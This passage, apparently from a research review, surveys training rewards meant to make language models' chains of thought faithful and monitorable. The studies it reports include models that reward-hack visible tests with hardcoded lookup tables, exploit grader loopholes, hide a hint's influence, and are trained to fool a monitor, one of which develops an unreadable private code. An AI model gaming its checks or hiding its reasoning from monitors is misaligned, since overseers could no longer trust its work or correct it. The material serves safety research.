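To find out whether the chains helped, the researchers also trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned finished on average 5.3 percentage points behind the one that didn't. Where at least one score ended high, reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence because it doesn't rest on CIR and SR alone. It also tests whether the model needs a chain, by checking whether it learns the task just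 as well without one.

CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Across tasks, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in SR (a rank correlation of 0.57) but had no clear relationship with gains in CIR (0.17). Training on the hardest problems in MATH raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

Even there, the paper's example shows that a more detailed chain can be unsound. The problem is to find the area of the region above $y = |x|$ and below $y = 3 - |x|$. The trained model describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and answers 4.5. The region is really a square with diagonals of length 3, which also has an area of 4.5.

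These experiments used an outcome reward, so applying their findings to likelihood rewards is an inference based on the similarity between the two. The inference is most reasonable for VeriFree, whose expected reward equals that of an exact-match checker. The results could still differ in either direction, because the supervised term may weaken reliance on the chain, while a likelihood reward can differ between two chains that end in the same answer.

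### A few expert chains, or a second reward

One possible reason for the low scores is that the model seldom wrote useful reasoning on these tasks, so training had nothing good to reinforce. To test this, Yu and colleagues at Stanford chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, most of them about logic or algorithms. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write step-by-step solutions, and fine-tuned Qwen on these chains without the final answers. Then they trained it with the outcome reward as before. These are the approximate scores at the end:

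| Expert chains | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without expert chains and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. So the model could learn to use written steps on these tasks, but it didn't learn to do so from the outcome reward alone.

Expert chains aren't always available, so the researchers also tried adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with equal weight. To save computation, they measured CIR at ten points along each chain. Either addition raised both scores and left accuracy about the same as with the outcome reward alone. According to a judge model, the chains also contained more concrete steps and calculations, though their wording became less varied.

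As in Markovian training, a chain could earn the SR reward by repeating the question. The researchers checked for this with a stricter version of SR that also removes paraphrases of the question from the chain. The stricter score rose too, so copying the question doesn't explain the whole improvement.

They report no similar check for CIR, and one of their examples suggests a problem. The task is to count the swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The CIR-trained model writes that it will fill in two lists, fills them with unexplained numbers such as 992, 210 and 689, and answers 557. Nobody could predict that answer from half the chain, so the chain would probably get a high CIR score. In the Stanford setup, a chain earns this part of the reward even if its answer is wrong.

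### How a model profits from an emptier chain

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, tested CIR as a reward on a different model and found that it damaged the reasoning. They trained Gemma-3-4B on puzzles about relationships between people and puzzles about filling in number grids, then tested it on five kinds of puzzles not used in training, such as combining given numbers to reach a target. Chains could be up to 4,096 tokens long, and the model got the extra reward only if its answer was right.

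Adding CIR to the outcome reward cut the average length of the chains from 1,890 tokens to 316. The share of steps that a judge model rated as informative also fell, from 52% to 31%.

This could happen because CIR is high when the model's answer stays unlikely until the end of the chain. A useful early step makes the answer easier to predict, which moves $p_k$ closer to $p_T$ and lowers the score. The chain that derived 408 step by step had a CIR of about 0.36. If another chain contained only vague remarks before a last line that gave 408, the answer's probability would stay at 0.05 at every cut, and CIR would be 0.49.

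CIR also discourages checking. If a chain reaches 408 after 40% of its length and the rest is double-checking, CIR is about 0.20, because the answer is already likely throughout the check. Deleting the check raises the score to 0.49. This may partly explain why the chains became so short, although the paper doesn't test it.

The paper's explanation is that the model guesses the answer when the chain is uninformative, so truncating the chain at any point is likely to change the answer. That fits the early-answering reward, which is the share of five truncated chains that lead to a different answer. Training with this reward shortened the average chain to 350 tokens. The explanation fits CIR less well, because if the final answer is a guess, $p_T$ is low too and the divergences are small.

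A reward based on the added-mistakes test had a different side effect. The test plants errors at five points in the chain, and the reward increases with each one that changes the final answer. A model can therefore score higher by failing to notice mistakes. The share of chains with signs of self-correction, such as the word "wait", fell from 18% under the outcome reward to 12%. On the number-combining puzzles, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

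A third experiment found no benefit from rewarding this kind of dependence. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up at a given moment in a group conversation. A correct decision earned 1 point, or 1.3 if cutting the chain of thought short would have changed it. After allowing for variation between training runs, performance was no better than with a reward for correct decisions alone. The decisions also did not come to depend more on the reasoning.

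Their control experiment suggests why. When they replaced the missing part of the chain with neutral filler of the same length, more decisions changed than when they cut it. Without any reasoning, this model chose to speak in almost every case, and any disruption to the chain pushed it back toward that default. A truncation reward can therefore make a model depend on having some text in the chain, regardless of its content. The effect may be strongest in yes-or-no decisions where the model strongly favors one answer by default.

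### CRoS: the same steps in a different order

CRoS (Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs) tries to avoid these problems by keeping every step and changing only the order. The program treats each line of the chain as one step and makes two shuffled copies. To ensure that the copies differ enough from the original, it draws random shuffles until it finds ones whose rank correlation with the original order is at most 0.3. It excludes chains with fewer than four steps.

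A frozen copy of the model from before training then scores the original and the shuffled chains. Let $\ell(z)$ be the average log-probability per token that this scorer gives to the model's answer after the question and chain $z$. With $\tilde z_1$ and $\tilde z_2$ as the shuffled copies, the CRoS score is

$$F(z) = \ell(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell(\tilde z_1) + \ell(\tilde z_2)\big).$$

A high score means the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order. The program ranks the chains that reached the right answer by this score and gives them bonuses spaced evenly from −0.3 for the lowest to +0.3 for the highest. With three right answers, the bonuses are −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Wrong answers get no bonus, and every right answer earns 1 point before its bonus, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

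For these chains, the model's answer is the reference answer, so $\ell(z)$ is a log-probability reward, computed by a frozen scorer and divided by the length of the answer. CRoS subtracts a comparison score that differs from chain to chain, so this score doesn't cancel out within the group as the no-chain score does. CRoS is therefore closely related to the rewards in JEPO and LaTRO, with an added term that specifically tests the chain.

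The scrambling test measures sensitivity to order, which isn't the same as good reasoning. In an invented example, a chain for 17 × 24 works through the steps and ends with "so the answer is 408". That line survives the shuffle, and the scorer can copy 408 from wherever it lands. If the probability of 408 falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, the chain scores 0.05. Another chain just lists 398, 418, 428 and 408 on separate lines, and the scorer tends to pick the last number. If shuffling lowers the probability of 408 from 0.60 to 0.30, this list of guesses scores 0.69. Good chains can also score low when their steps are independent, because steps like 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 can come in either order.

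To show that CRoS responds less to changes in content, the researchers inserted a sentence that gives away the answer at different places in the chain. The early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the added-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the CRoS score only from 0.07 to 0.12. But CRoS is a difference in log-probabilities and the other two are shares of changed answers, so the ranges aren't directly comparable. Relative to its lowest value, the CRoS score varied slightly more than the added-mistakes score. The early-answering score should also depend on where the sentence is inserted, because the steps after it have less effect on the final answer.

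### What CRoS improved, and what it cost

Here are the main results for Gemma-3-4B, in percent. The researchers measured hint acknowledgment on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer from right to wrong. Sycophancy here means giving in to hints.

| Reward | Accuracy on unseen puzzles | Hint acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.0 | 20.2 | 10.6 |
| Outcome | 41.8 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
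| Outcome and early answering | 34.2 | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| Outcome and CIR | 34.2 | 10.7 | 19.1 |
| Outcome and added mistakes | 43.0 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| Outcome and SR | 43.8 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| Outcome and CRoS | 46.8 | 34.0 | 21.8 |

CRoS also kept the chains long, at 1,762 tokens. Its lead in accuracy is less certain than it appears in the table, because each kind of puzzle had only 100 test problems. With 500 problems each, CRoS scored 44.9% and the outcome reward 43.6%. The lead was more consistent across five difficulty levels, where CRoS averaged 40.2% and the outcome reward 38.5%. The larger Gemma-3-12B also did better with CRoS (53.6% against 50.6% over the five levels), though not on the hardest puzzles. Mendi and Bent found that results varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between different rewards, so testing whether a gap of one or two points is real requires repeated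 training.

Yu and colleagues' CRoS paper also reports better reasoning, measured by how often a judge model accepted both the answer and the chain. In single attempts, the judge accepted both 19.4% of the time with CRoS and 18.8% with the outcome reward. But CRoS also produced more right answers (45.8% against 44.2%). With either reward, about 42% to 43% of right answers came with a chain the judge accepted, the same as before training, so by this measure CRoS did not make the reasoning behind right answers any sounder. The share for CIR was also 42%, so its short chains were apparently no more likely to be wrong.

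The improvement in hint acknowledgment is clearer. CRoS did best on all four kinds of hint. It also did best under a stricter standard that required the chain to name the source of the hint, with acknowledgment at 26.0%, compared with 13.3% for the outcome reward and 7.2% for CIR. Even so, about two thirds of the chains from the CRoS model did not acknowledge a hint that had changed the answer.

In one example, the CRoS model's reliance on a planted wrong answer is visible to an auditor, but the model still gives that answer. The task is to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, and the planted metadata gives 0.24609375. The model trained on added mistakes writes the correct multiplication but states the planted number as its result. The CRoS model correctly calculates 0.234375, notes that the metadata gives a different figure, and then answers with the planted one.

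CRoS raised the share of hint influence that the model acknowledged, but unacknowledged influence may have become more common too. Multiplying the average rates gives a rough estimate of how often it occurred. With the outcome reward, the model gave in to a hint in 13.9% of cases and didn't acknowledge it in about four fifths of those, or roughly 11% of all cases. With CRoS, it gave in 21.8% of the time and didn't acknowledge the hint in about two thirds of those cases, or roughly 14% of all cases.

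CRoS also made the model less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer. On one set of impossible questions, it declined 4.0% of the time, compared with 7.6% after outcome training and 11.3% before any training. On AbstentionBench, a broader test of when a model should decline, the corresponding figures were 64.9%, 68.7% and 70.2%. The researchers think this may be an inherent drawback, because a model that relies more on its written reasoning is more likely to give a dubious answer that it wrote there.

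Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, found a similar association in models they had not specially trained. They removed one sentence at a time from the chains of 16 models and found that the models whose answers depended more on individual sentences were also more sycophantic. They attribute the strong dependence they saw in models such as o4-mini to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This explanation seems to conflict with the Stanford results. They also classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training partly because of how it behaved, so that part of the argument is circular.

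### Why the two studies disagree about CIR

Both results could be right, because the models started with different kinds of chains. On many of the Stanford tasks, the chain had already shrunk to a vague sentence, so the only way to raise CIR was to write something the answer depended on. Longer chains did tend to have higher CIR. Gemma's chains averaged more than 1,300 tokens before training, and reasoning already helped on the test puzzles, so there was a lot of useful text to remove, including early results and checks that lower CIR.

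The two groups also judged success differently. The main evidence for CIR at Stanford is that CIR and SR rose, but one of them was always the score being rewarded. Each reward also raised the other score, which makes this evidence more convincing, but neither score measures whether a model discloses that it used a hint. The CRoS tests do measure that, along with accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles. However, they used Gemma-3-4B itself as the verifier for SR. It is a weaker model than gpt-4o-mini, which might have made the SR reward less useful.

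Even within the CRoS experiments, CIR's results depended on the training data. With training only on the number grids, CIR reached 43.4% on the unseen puzzles, ahead of the outcome reward's 39.2% and close to CRoS's 45.0%. With training on a mix of five games, CIR scored 39.2%, below the outcome reward's 40.8%. CIR is therefore an unreliable reward, but it isn't always harmful.

Some of CRoS's advantage comes from ranking the scores within each group, which the main comparison did only for CRoS. Ranking raised CIR's average accuracy over the five difficulty levels from 30.2% to 34.0%. Without ranking, CRoS averaged 34.5%, worse than the outcome reward's 38.0%. When both used ranking and the same weight, CRoS still averaged 41.3% against CIR's 34.1%, so scrambling seems to work better than truncation for this model.

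The balance between the two parts of the reward may also explain why REMUL had trouble combining them. Sivakumaran and colleagues added a reward for agreement with the listeners to one for right answers, and the reward for right answers hardly rose during training. Agreement was worth up to 9 points and a right answer only 3. CRoS adds at most 0.3, and only to right answers, so the model can't gain by giving up accuracy.

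### Models rely more on the chain when the task is harder

Another way to get chains of thought that affect the answer is to choose tasks the model can't do without them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how strongly a model's reliance on its chain depends on the difficulty of the task. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They counted the error as carrying through if the new final answer was wrong.

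| Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Errors that carried through |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had changed numbers on GSM8K and inserted false statements on the other two. To separate the effect of the kind of error from that of difficulty, they also tried false statements on GSM8K, and 6.5% carried through. Changed numbers on the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard carried through 64.5% of the time. A statistical model of 28,584 continuations explained part of the variation, and difficulty accounted for 98.8% of that part and the type of error for 0.8%.

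The pattern is probably real, but the size of the effect is uncertain. People who labeled a random sample found that errors carried through in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels, though the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same. A model that only just solved a hard problem may also fail after any disturbance, even if it wasn't following the corrupted step. Among MMLU subjects, the rate was highest (53.7%) for global facts, which mostly requires recall. There the model may have been deferring to a confident false statement rather than depending on its reasoning.

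Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend, with 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% on the three benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained for reasoning showed a weaker trend, with 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. That model may have been better at catching the planted errors.

For a likelihood reward, these results support training on questions that the model can't yet answer without reasoning. They also fit the finding that CRoS improved the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy more on harder puzzles, although the 12-billion-parameter model did not show this pattern.

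### When outcome training helps unasked

Ordinary outcome training sometimes makes chains more informative without any reward for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked this in Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They define monitorability as how well another model can tell from the chain whether something, such as a planted hint, influenced the answer. Their main score multiplies the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced cases that it clears. For example, catching 80% and clearing 90% gives a score of 0.72.

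The effect depended on the training data. Within the first 300 steps, the score rose by at most 0.06 on average with science questions, 0.11 with mathematics and 0.17 with tasks that require following precise instructions. These figures come from the best checkpoint in that period, so they probably overstate the typical gain. Over the next 500 steps, the score fell by 0.04 with mathematics, didn't rise with science, and rose by another 0.09 with a mixture of all the data. Monitorability didn't reliably improve when accuracy did.

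This may help explain why other hint tests found small effects of outcome training in both directions.

It isn't clear that the gains came from greater reliance on the chain. Checkpoints with higher monitorability tended to produce less varied responses. They also tended to give more weight to the prompt in their attention, the mechanism the network uses to draw on earlier text, and their answers gave less weight to the reasoning. But attention is only a rough guide to influence. When the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a chain, the more monitorable checkpoints of Qwen3-4B were generally more likely to follow the altered text. Results for the smaller model were mixed.

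Harder test questions were less monitorable. This may be compatible with Jia and Mu's apparently opposite finding, because corrupting steps tests whether a model needs its written reasoning, and planting hints tests whether that reasoning is complete. On a hard question, a model may need its written steps and still take the final answer from a hint it doesn't mention.

Xiong and colleagues also found lower monitorability after training on hard questions. It averaged 0.21 when they used mathematics problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in no more than half of its attempts, compared with 0.39 for easier problems. They suspect that right answers were too rare for the model to learn much from the outcome reward. A likelihood reward might do better, because it can still give chains different scores when none of them leads to the right answer, but nobody has compared the two rewards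 on monitorability.

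## Blocking the direct route from question to answer during training

CIR, SR and CRoS reward a model for relying on its chain of thought. Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed what the model can learn from it. Under an ordinary outcome reward, a correct answer reinforces everything that helped produce it, including any tendency to get the answer directly from the question. Their methods weaken or block the part of the training signal that reinforces this tendency, so the model learns mainly from the part that passes through the chain.

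### Measuring the two routes

To measure sufficiency, they give the chain alone to a separate model and compute the entropy of its predicted answers. They use a separate model to test whether the chain is informative to an outside reader.

For completeness and necessity, they stop the answer tokens from attending to either the question or the chain. They then measure how far the model's prediction moves:

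$$\text{direct effect} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(a \mid q,z)\,\|\,p(a \mid z)\big), \qquad \text{necessity} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(a \mid q,z)\,\|\,p(a \mid q)\big).$$

A complete chain should have a low direct effect, and a necessary chain should have a high necessity score. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and gives 408 a probability of 0.95 with its chain and 0.05 without it. If we count only two outcomes, 408 and any other answer, the necessity score is 2.65 nats. If the model is asked for 7 × 8 and gives 56 a probability of 0.995 with its chain and 0.99 without it, the score is 0.002 nats.

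They also use gradients. Let $g_t$ be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to token $t$'s embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. It shows how much a tiny change to that token would affect the answer. The chain's share is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in z} g_t}{\sum_{t \in q,\,z,\,a} g_t},$$

and the question's share, which measures the direct route, has the same form. A longer chain adds more terms to the numerator, so a rising chain share may partly reflect length.

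To check these measures, the researchers compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen's chains acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. The entropy measure and both gradient shares also ranked Qwen as more faithful. The KL necessity score ranked DeepSeek as more faithful, because removing the chain changed Qwen's predictions less.

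This score may have been right, although Jia and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable. Acknowledging a hint is evidence that the chain is complete, but only weak evidence that the chain is necessary. If the hint alone determines the answer, the model will give that answer with or without a chain, even if the chain openly mentions the hint. In the REMUL experiments, rewarding hint mentions even made answers less sensitive to mistakes in the chain. The check also ranks only two models, so a worthless measure would get the order right half the time.

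When the model was nearly certain of its answer, the KL measure of the direct effect depended heavily on how certain the model was, so the researchers rely mainly on the gradient shares.

### Four ways to restrict the update

All four methods keep the sampled responses, rewards and advantages of ordinary training. They change the step where the training program runs each response through the model again to compute the weight update.

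The update mask hides the question from the answer tokens during this second pass. The attention score $s_{ij}$ determines how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, and the mask sets $s_{ij} = -\infty$ whenever $i$ is in the answer and $j$ is in the question. This makes the attention weight zero, so the question can influence the predicted answer only through the chain. The drawback is a mismatch with generation, when the answer tokens could attend to the question.

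The gradient mask removes the mismatch. The answer tokens attend to the question as usual, but the program treats those connections as constants when it computes the gradient, so training can't directly strengthen the answer's attention to the question.

CoT Gradient lets only the chain's positions change the weights. A layer applies the same weight matrix $W$ to every token, so an ordinary update adds up contributions from the question, the chain and the answer. Let $m$ be 1 at chain positions and 0 elsewhere, and let $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) keep a value but block its gradient. Each layer then computes

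$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + \big(X \odot (1-m)\big)\,\mathrm{sg}(W) + b,$$

where $X$ is the layer's input. The output is the same as before, but only the first term can change $W$. The answer's loss still matters, because its gradient flows back to the chain positions.

The last method, FACT (faithfulness-adversarial CoT training), disturbs the question's internal representation. It computes

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}),$$

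a small change in the direction that increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$, adds it to the representation and trains on the result. A shortcut that depends on fine details of the question then becomes less dependable, while the text of the chain stays intact.

The two masks are inefficient for long texts because, unlike CoT Gradient and FACT, they don't work with the fast attention software that most training relies on.

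### A hint that is right three times in four

In the first experiment, Gemma 3 1B was trained on multiplication and division problems that came with a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, accuracy ended near 75%, which is what a model would get by always copying the guess. The model followed wrong guesses more and more often during training, but its chains of thought seldom contained the guessed number.

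All four methods made the guessed number appear much more often in the chain of thought. CoT Gradient also led to substantially more right answers when the guess was wrong, so it reduced reliance on the shortcut as well as exposing it. Counting mentions is a loose measure, though, because when the guess is right, a chain that works out the answer contains the guessed number anyway.

In a second, more convincing test, the researchers changed the guessed number in either the question or the chain and compared how far each change moved the model's prediction. During ordinary training, the number in the question came to matter more than the number in the chain. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, both numbers mattered about equally or the one in the chain mattered more. FACT's results were less consistent.

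### Shortcuts that become visible but no rarer

In the second experiment, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs. The reward depended only on visible tests, so the model could also pass by hardcoding a lookup table of the test inputs and their expected outputs. Under every method, nearly all programs eventually passed the visible tests, but the pass rate on hidden tests stalled at about 32% and lookup tables became more common.

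After ordinary training, the chains almost never contained the lookup table. They contained it far more often after training with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, but the gradient mask did no better than ordinary training. The pattern also held when a judge model read the chains and when the experiment was repeated with Gemma 3 12B.

In the paper's example, the ordinary model's chain of thought describes a sensible way to compare grids, but its program is a lookup table. In the chains from the three successful methods, the table appears but is presented as "a corrected version" of the code. An auditor who reads that code can spot the trick, even though it is not identified as one in the chain.

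In the third experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only at test time. They compared only CoT Gradient with ordinary training, because the masks required too much compute. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. But as ordinary training went on, acknowledgment of the hint became less common in the chains of misled responses. With CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgment held steady, and a looser measure of mentions reached about 90%. The explicit measure is better evidence, since a misled chain may contain the hinted value simply because that value is its conclusion.

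This is encouraging for auditors because the training data contained no such hints. But in both experiments the model took the shortcut as often as before. Reducing this would require a better reward or a more robust model.

### What an attention mask leaves open

When the answer is blocked from attending to the question, the question can still influence it through the internal states of the chain tokens. Each chain token attends to the question as the model writes, so its state can hold information that never appears in the text. In a chain for 7 × 8, the state at a comma might already encode 56.

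Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, acknowledge this about their own method, which also masks the question when the model is in use. They fine-tune the model beforehand on altered examples, training only on the answer tokens. Some examples pair the same question with a chain that leads to a different answer, while others keep the chain and add a misleading hint to the question.

For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, replacing the chain with dots originally changed the answer in 4.2% of cases. The figure was 7.8% with fine-tuning alone, 61.0% with the mask alone and 63.6% with both. Accuracy stayed between 92% and 95% throughout. Some of the mask's effect is built in, because a model that can't attend to the question has little left to work from once dots replace the chain. Fine-tuning alone had little effect, so methods that restore the question after training,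 as Jia and colleagues' methods do, may also do little to make answers depend on the chain.

Masking the question also gave better accuracy and faithfulness than deleting it before the answer, presumably because the chain's internal states keep useful information. CASE also warns that training the chain alone to determine the answer may produce chains that simply reveal the answer. Markovian training carries the same risk, but its scorer reads only the chain's text, so the question can't leak through hidden states.

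### Would this help with a likelihood reward?

Jia and colleagues tested their methods only with outcome rewards, not with a likelihood reward. They point out that the methods could in principle be combined with a different reward, since the methods change only the update. Combining them with a likelihood reward is worth testing because the supervised term in JEPO, LaTRO and VeriFree can strengthen the direct route from the question to the reference answer.

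The update mask would block the most direct form of this. But even with the question hidden, training on the reference answer after a chain that reaches a wrong result teaches the model to contradict the chain. So the term would still need a low weight after bad chains, which VeriFree and JEPO's tighter bound provide.

A mask might also have discouraged chain collapse in Meta's experiments on proofs, because the model would have had almost no chain to use when predicting the proof. But the few remaining formatting tokens could still carry some information about the question in their internal states, and an experiment would be needed to show how much that matters.

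### How much a chain can tell a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, do change the reward. They start from what a monitor needs. The monitor reads the question and the chain and predicts some property $y$ of the output $a$, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Let $\delta$ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the chain as well as the question. They prove that

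$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(y; z \mid q)},$$

so a chain with 0.02 nats of information about the property can add at most 20 percentage points. Because the property depends only on the output and the question,

$$I(a; z \mid q) = I(y; z \mid q) + I(a; z \mid y, q).$$

A chain must therefore carry information about the output to help the monitor, but that isn't enough. The information might concern only the names of a program's variables, which wouldn't help the monitor detect cheating.

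Real monitors may also misjudge which output will follow the chain (the information gap) or whether that output has the property (elicitation error). Using the model itself as the monitor closes the information gap, but elicitation error remains.

### Rewarding information about the model's own output

For each response, Anwar and colleagues compare the probability of the model's output after its own chain with its average probability over all the chains sampled for that question:

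$$r_i = \frac{1}{|a_i|}\left[\log p(a_i \mid q, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} p(a_i \mid q, z_k)\right].$$

They use groups of 16 responses, rescale and cap the result, and add it to the other rewards. The subtracted term generally differs between responses, so it doesn't cancel out within the group as a no-chain score for the reference answer would.

Two invented chains of thought for 17 × 24 show how this differs from a likelihood reward. Each answer is a single token, and each chain makes its own result 95% likely and a different result 1% likely.

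| Group | Result of the chain | Log-probability reward for 408 | Information reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong | 408 | −0.05 | 0.68 |
| One right, one wrong | 398 | −4.61 | 0.68 |
| Both right | 408 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Both right | 408 | −0.05 | 0 |

The information reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so training for accuracy requires another reward. The information reward favors chains that openly lead to a wrong answer or a cheating program, whereas a likelihood reward would penalize such chains. If every response in a group gives the reference answer, the subtracted term is the same for all of them, and the two rewards rank the chains identically unless the cap applies.

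The information reward strengthens the link from chain to answer, but it doesn't require the chain to be complete. For example, if a planted hint leads every response to the same answer, the question already reveals that answer, and the reward is close to zero whether or not the chains mention the hint.

### Less cheating, at some cost in accuracy

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on three tasks with loopholes. Python programs had to pass two visible tests, while a third was hidden. A mathematics checker accepted the right answer or any negative number. Translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, only had to compile, so an empty statement would pass. Some runs added a reward for not arousing a monitor's suspicion, and some also added the information reward. All figures are percentages.

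| Task | Reward | Cheating | Genuinely correct | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 95.7 | 3.3 | 92.5 |
| Python | Task and monitor | 72.0 | 25.4 | 28.5 |
| Python | All three | 11.9 | 71.2 | 88.9 |
| Mathematics | Task only | 99.1 | 0.6 | 31.9 |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 96.9 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Mathematics | All three | 1.3 | 19.0 | 94.3 |
| Lean | Task only | 85.1 | 13.6 | 16.0 |
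| Lean | Task and monitor | 98.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Lean | All three | 25.8 | 23.3 | 51.2 |

In mathematics and Lean, the chains looked like genuine work even without any pressure from a monitor, but the output then exploited the loophole. An outcome reward alone can therefore lead to answers that don't follow from the chain.

Cheating fell sharply, but the monitor's accuracy is harder to interpret because it depends on how common cheating is. With all three rewards, a monitor that always answered "honest" would be right about 88% of the time on Python, 99% on mathematics and 74% on Lean. The real monitor was barely better than that on Python and worse on the other two, so its accuracy is not evidence that it could catch the remaining cheating. The evidence that the chains became more informative is stronger. A judge rated how fully they covered the reasoning behind the output on a scale from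 0 to 4, and the rating rose from 0.81 with the task reward alone to 2.60 on Python, and from 0.98 to 2.47 on Lean.

The information reward also has a drawback. Training on the three rewards together produced a smaller share of genuinely correct answers than training on a reward without the loophole, which produced 78.3% in Python, 23.6% in mathematics and 34.1% in Lean.

### Copies and private codes

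A model could raise the information reward by copying its output into the chain. On Lean, 53.0% of chains contained the whole output, but none did after training on the reward without this loophole. The copies typically began more than halfway through the chain, and the model sometimes revised them, so they seem to have served as drafts. In a separate test, when researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of chains with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. However, a judge found deliberate gaming in only 0.9% of responses.

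A private code is a more serious risk. Because the reward uses the model's own probabilities, a chain that only the model can decode scores as well as a readable one. Anwar and colleagues tested this on simple equations by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for getting the answer right while convincing the monitor that it would fail. In one of five runs with the information reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by putting mistakes in the chain and then ignoring them. In the remaining run, its chains became unreadable and received by far the highest information scores, but its accuracy collapsed. The researchers suggest using another model to compute the probabilities, which should discourage such codes, but they haven't tried it.

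### Combining the reward with a restricted update

A follow-up by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), *Monitorability Is Trainable*, uses the information reward in a separate training stage, without a task reward or a monitor. It gives the top quarter of chains in each group the same reward, so that training concentrates on the less informative ones. It also penalizes changes in how the model turns a given chain into an output, which discourages a new private code. The information reward trains only the chain tokens and the penalty trains only the output tokens, so this method changes both the reward and the update.

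The researchers applied it to a model that had learned to cheat on the Python tests and hide it:

| Training | Cheating | Genuinely correct | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The monitor's results are easier to interpret here because the catches and the false alarms are separate. With the penalty, the monitor still missed more than three in five cheating programs. Undetected cheating, estimated by multiplying the average rates, fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. When the researchers swapped chains between the old and new models, the gain in correct programs came mainly from the new chains. The old model could already write correct code after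 such chains, but it had rarely produced them itself.

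## Scoring every step: likelihood as process supervision

Most of the rewards so far give a whole chain one score, so training makes its good and bad steps more or less likely together. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so it can credit the step that solved the problem and penalize a wrong step even when the final answer is right. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two 6s. An outcome reward gives this chain full marks because the answer is correct, and a likelihood reward would score it about as highly. Anyone checking the steps would reject it because the method is invalid.

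### From human labels to automatic ones

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but in the best model trained on final answers alone, 12.4% of the correct answers had at least one wrong step, compared with 3.8% after training with feedback on steps. These rates are rough because the human raters often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both raters saw gives 2.1% and 0.5%, and counting those that either rater saw gives 22.8% and 7.1%.

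In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and trained a reward model based on GPT-4 to predict them. When this model picked the best of many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of a 500-problem MATH test. On recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The researchers didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results show that step labels produce a better reward model, but not that they lead to better chains of thought.

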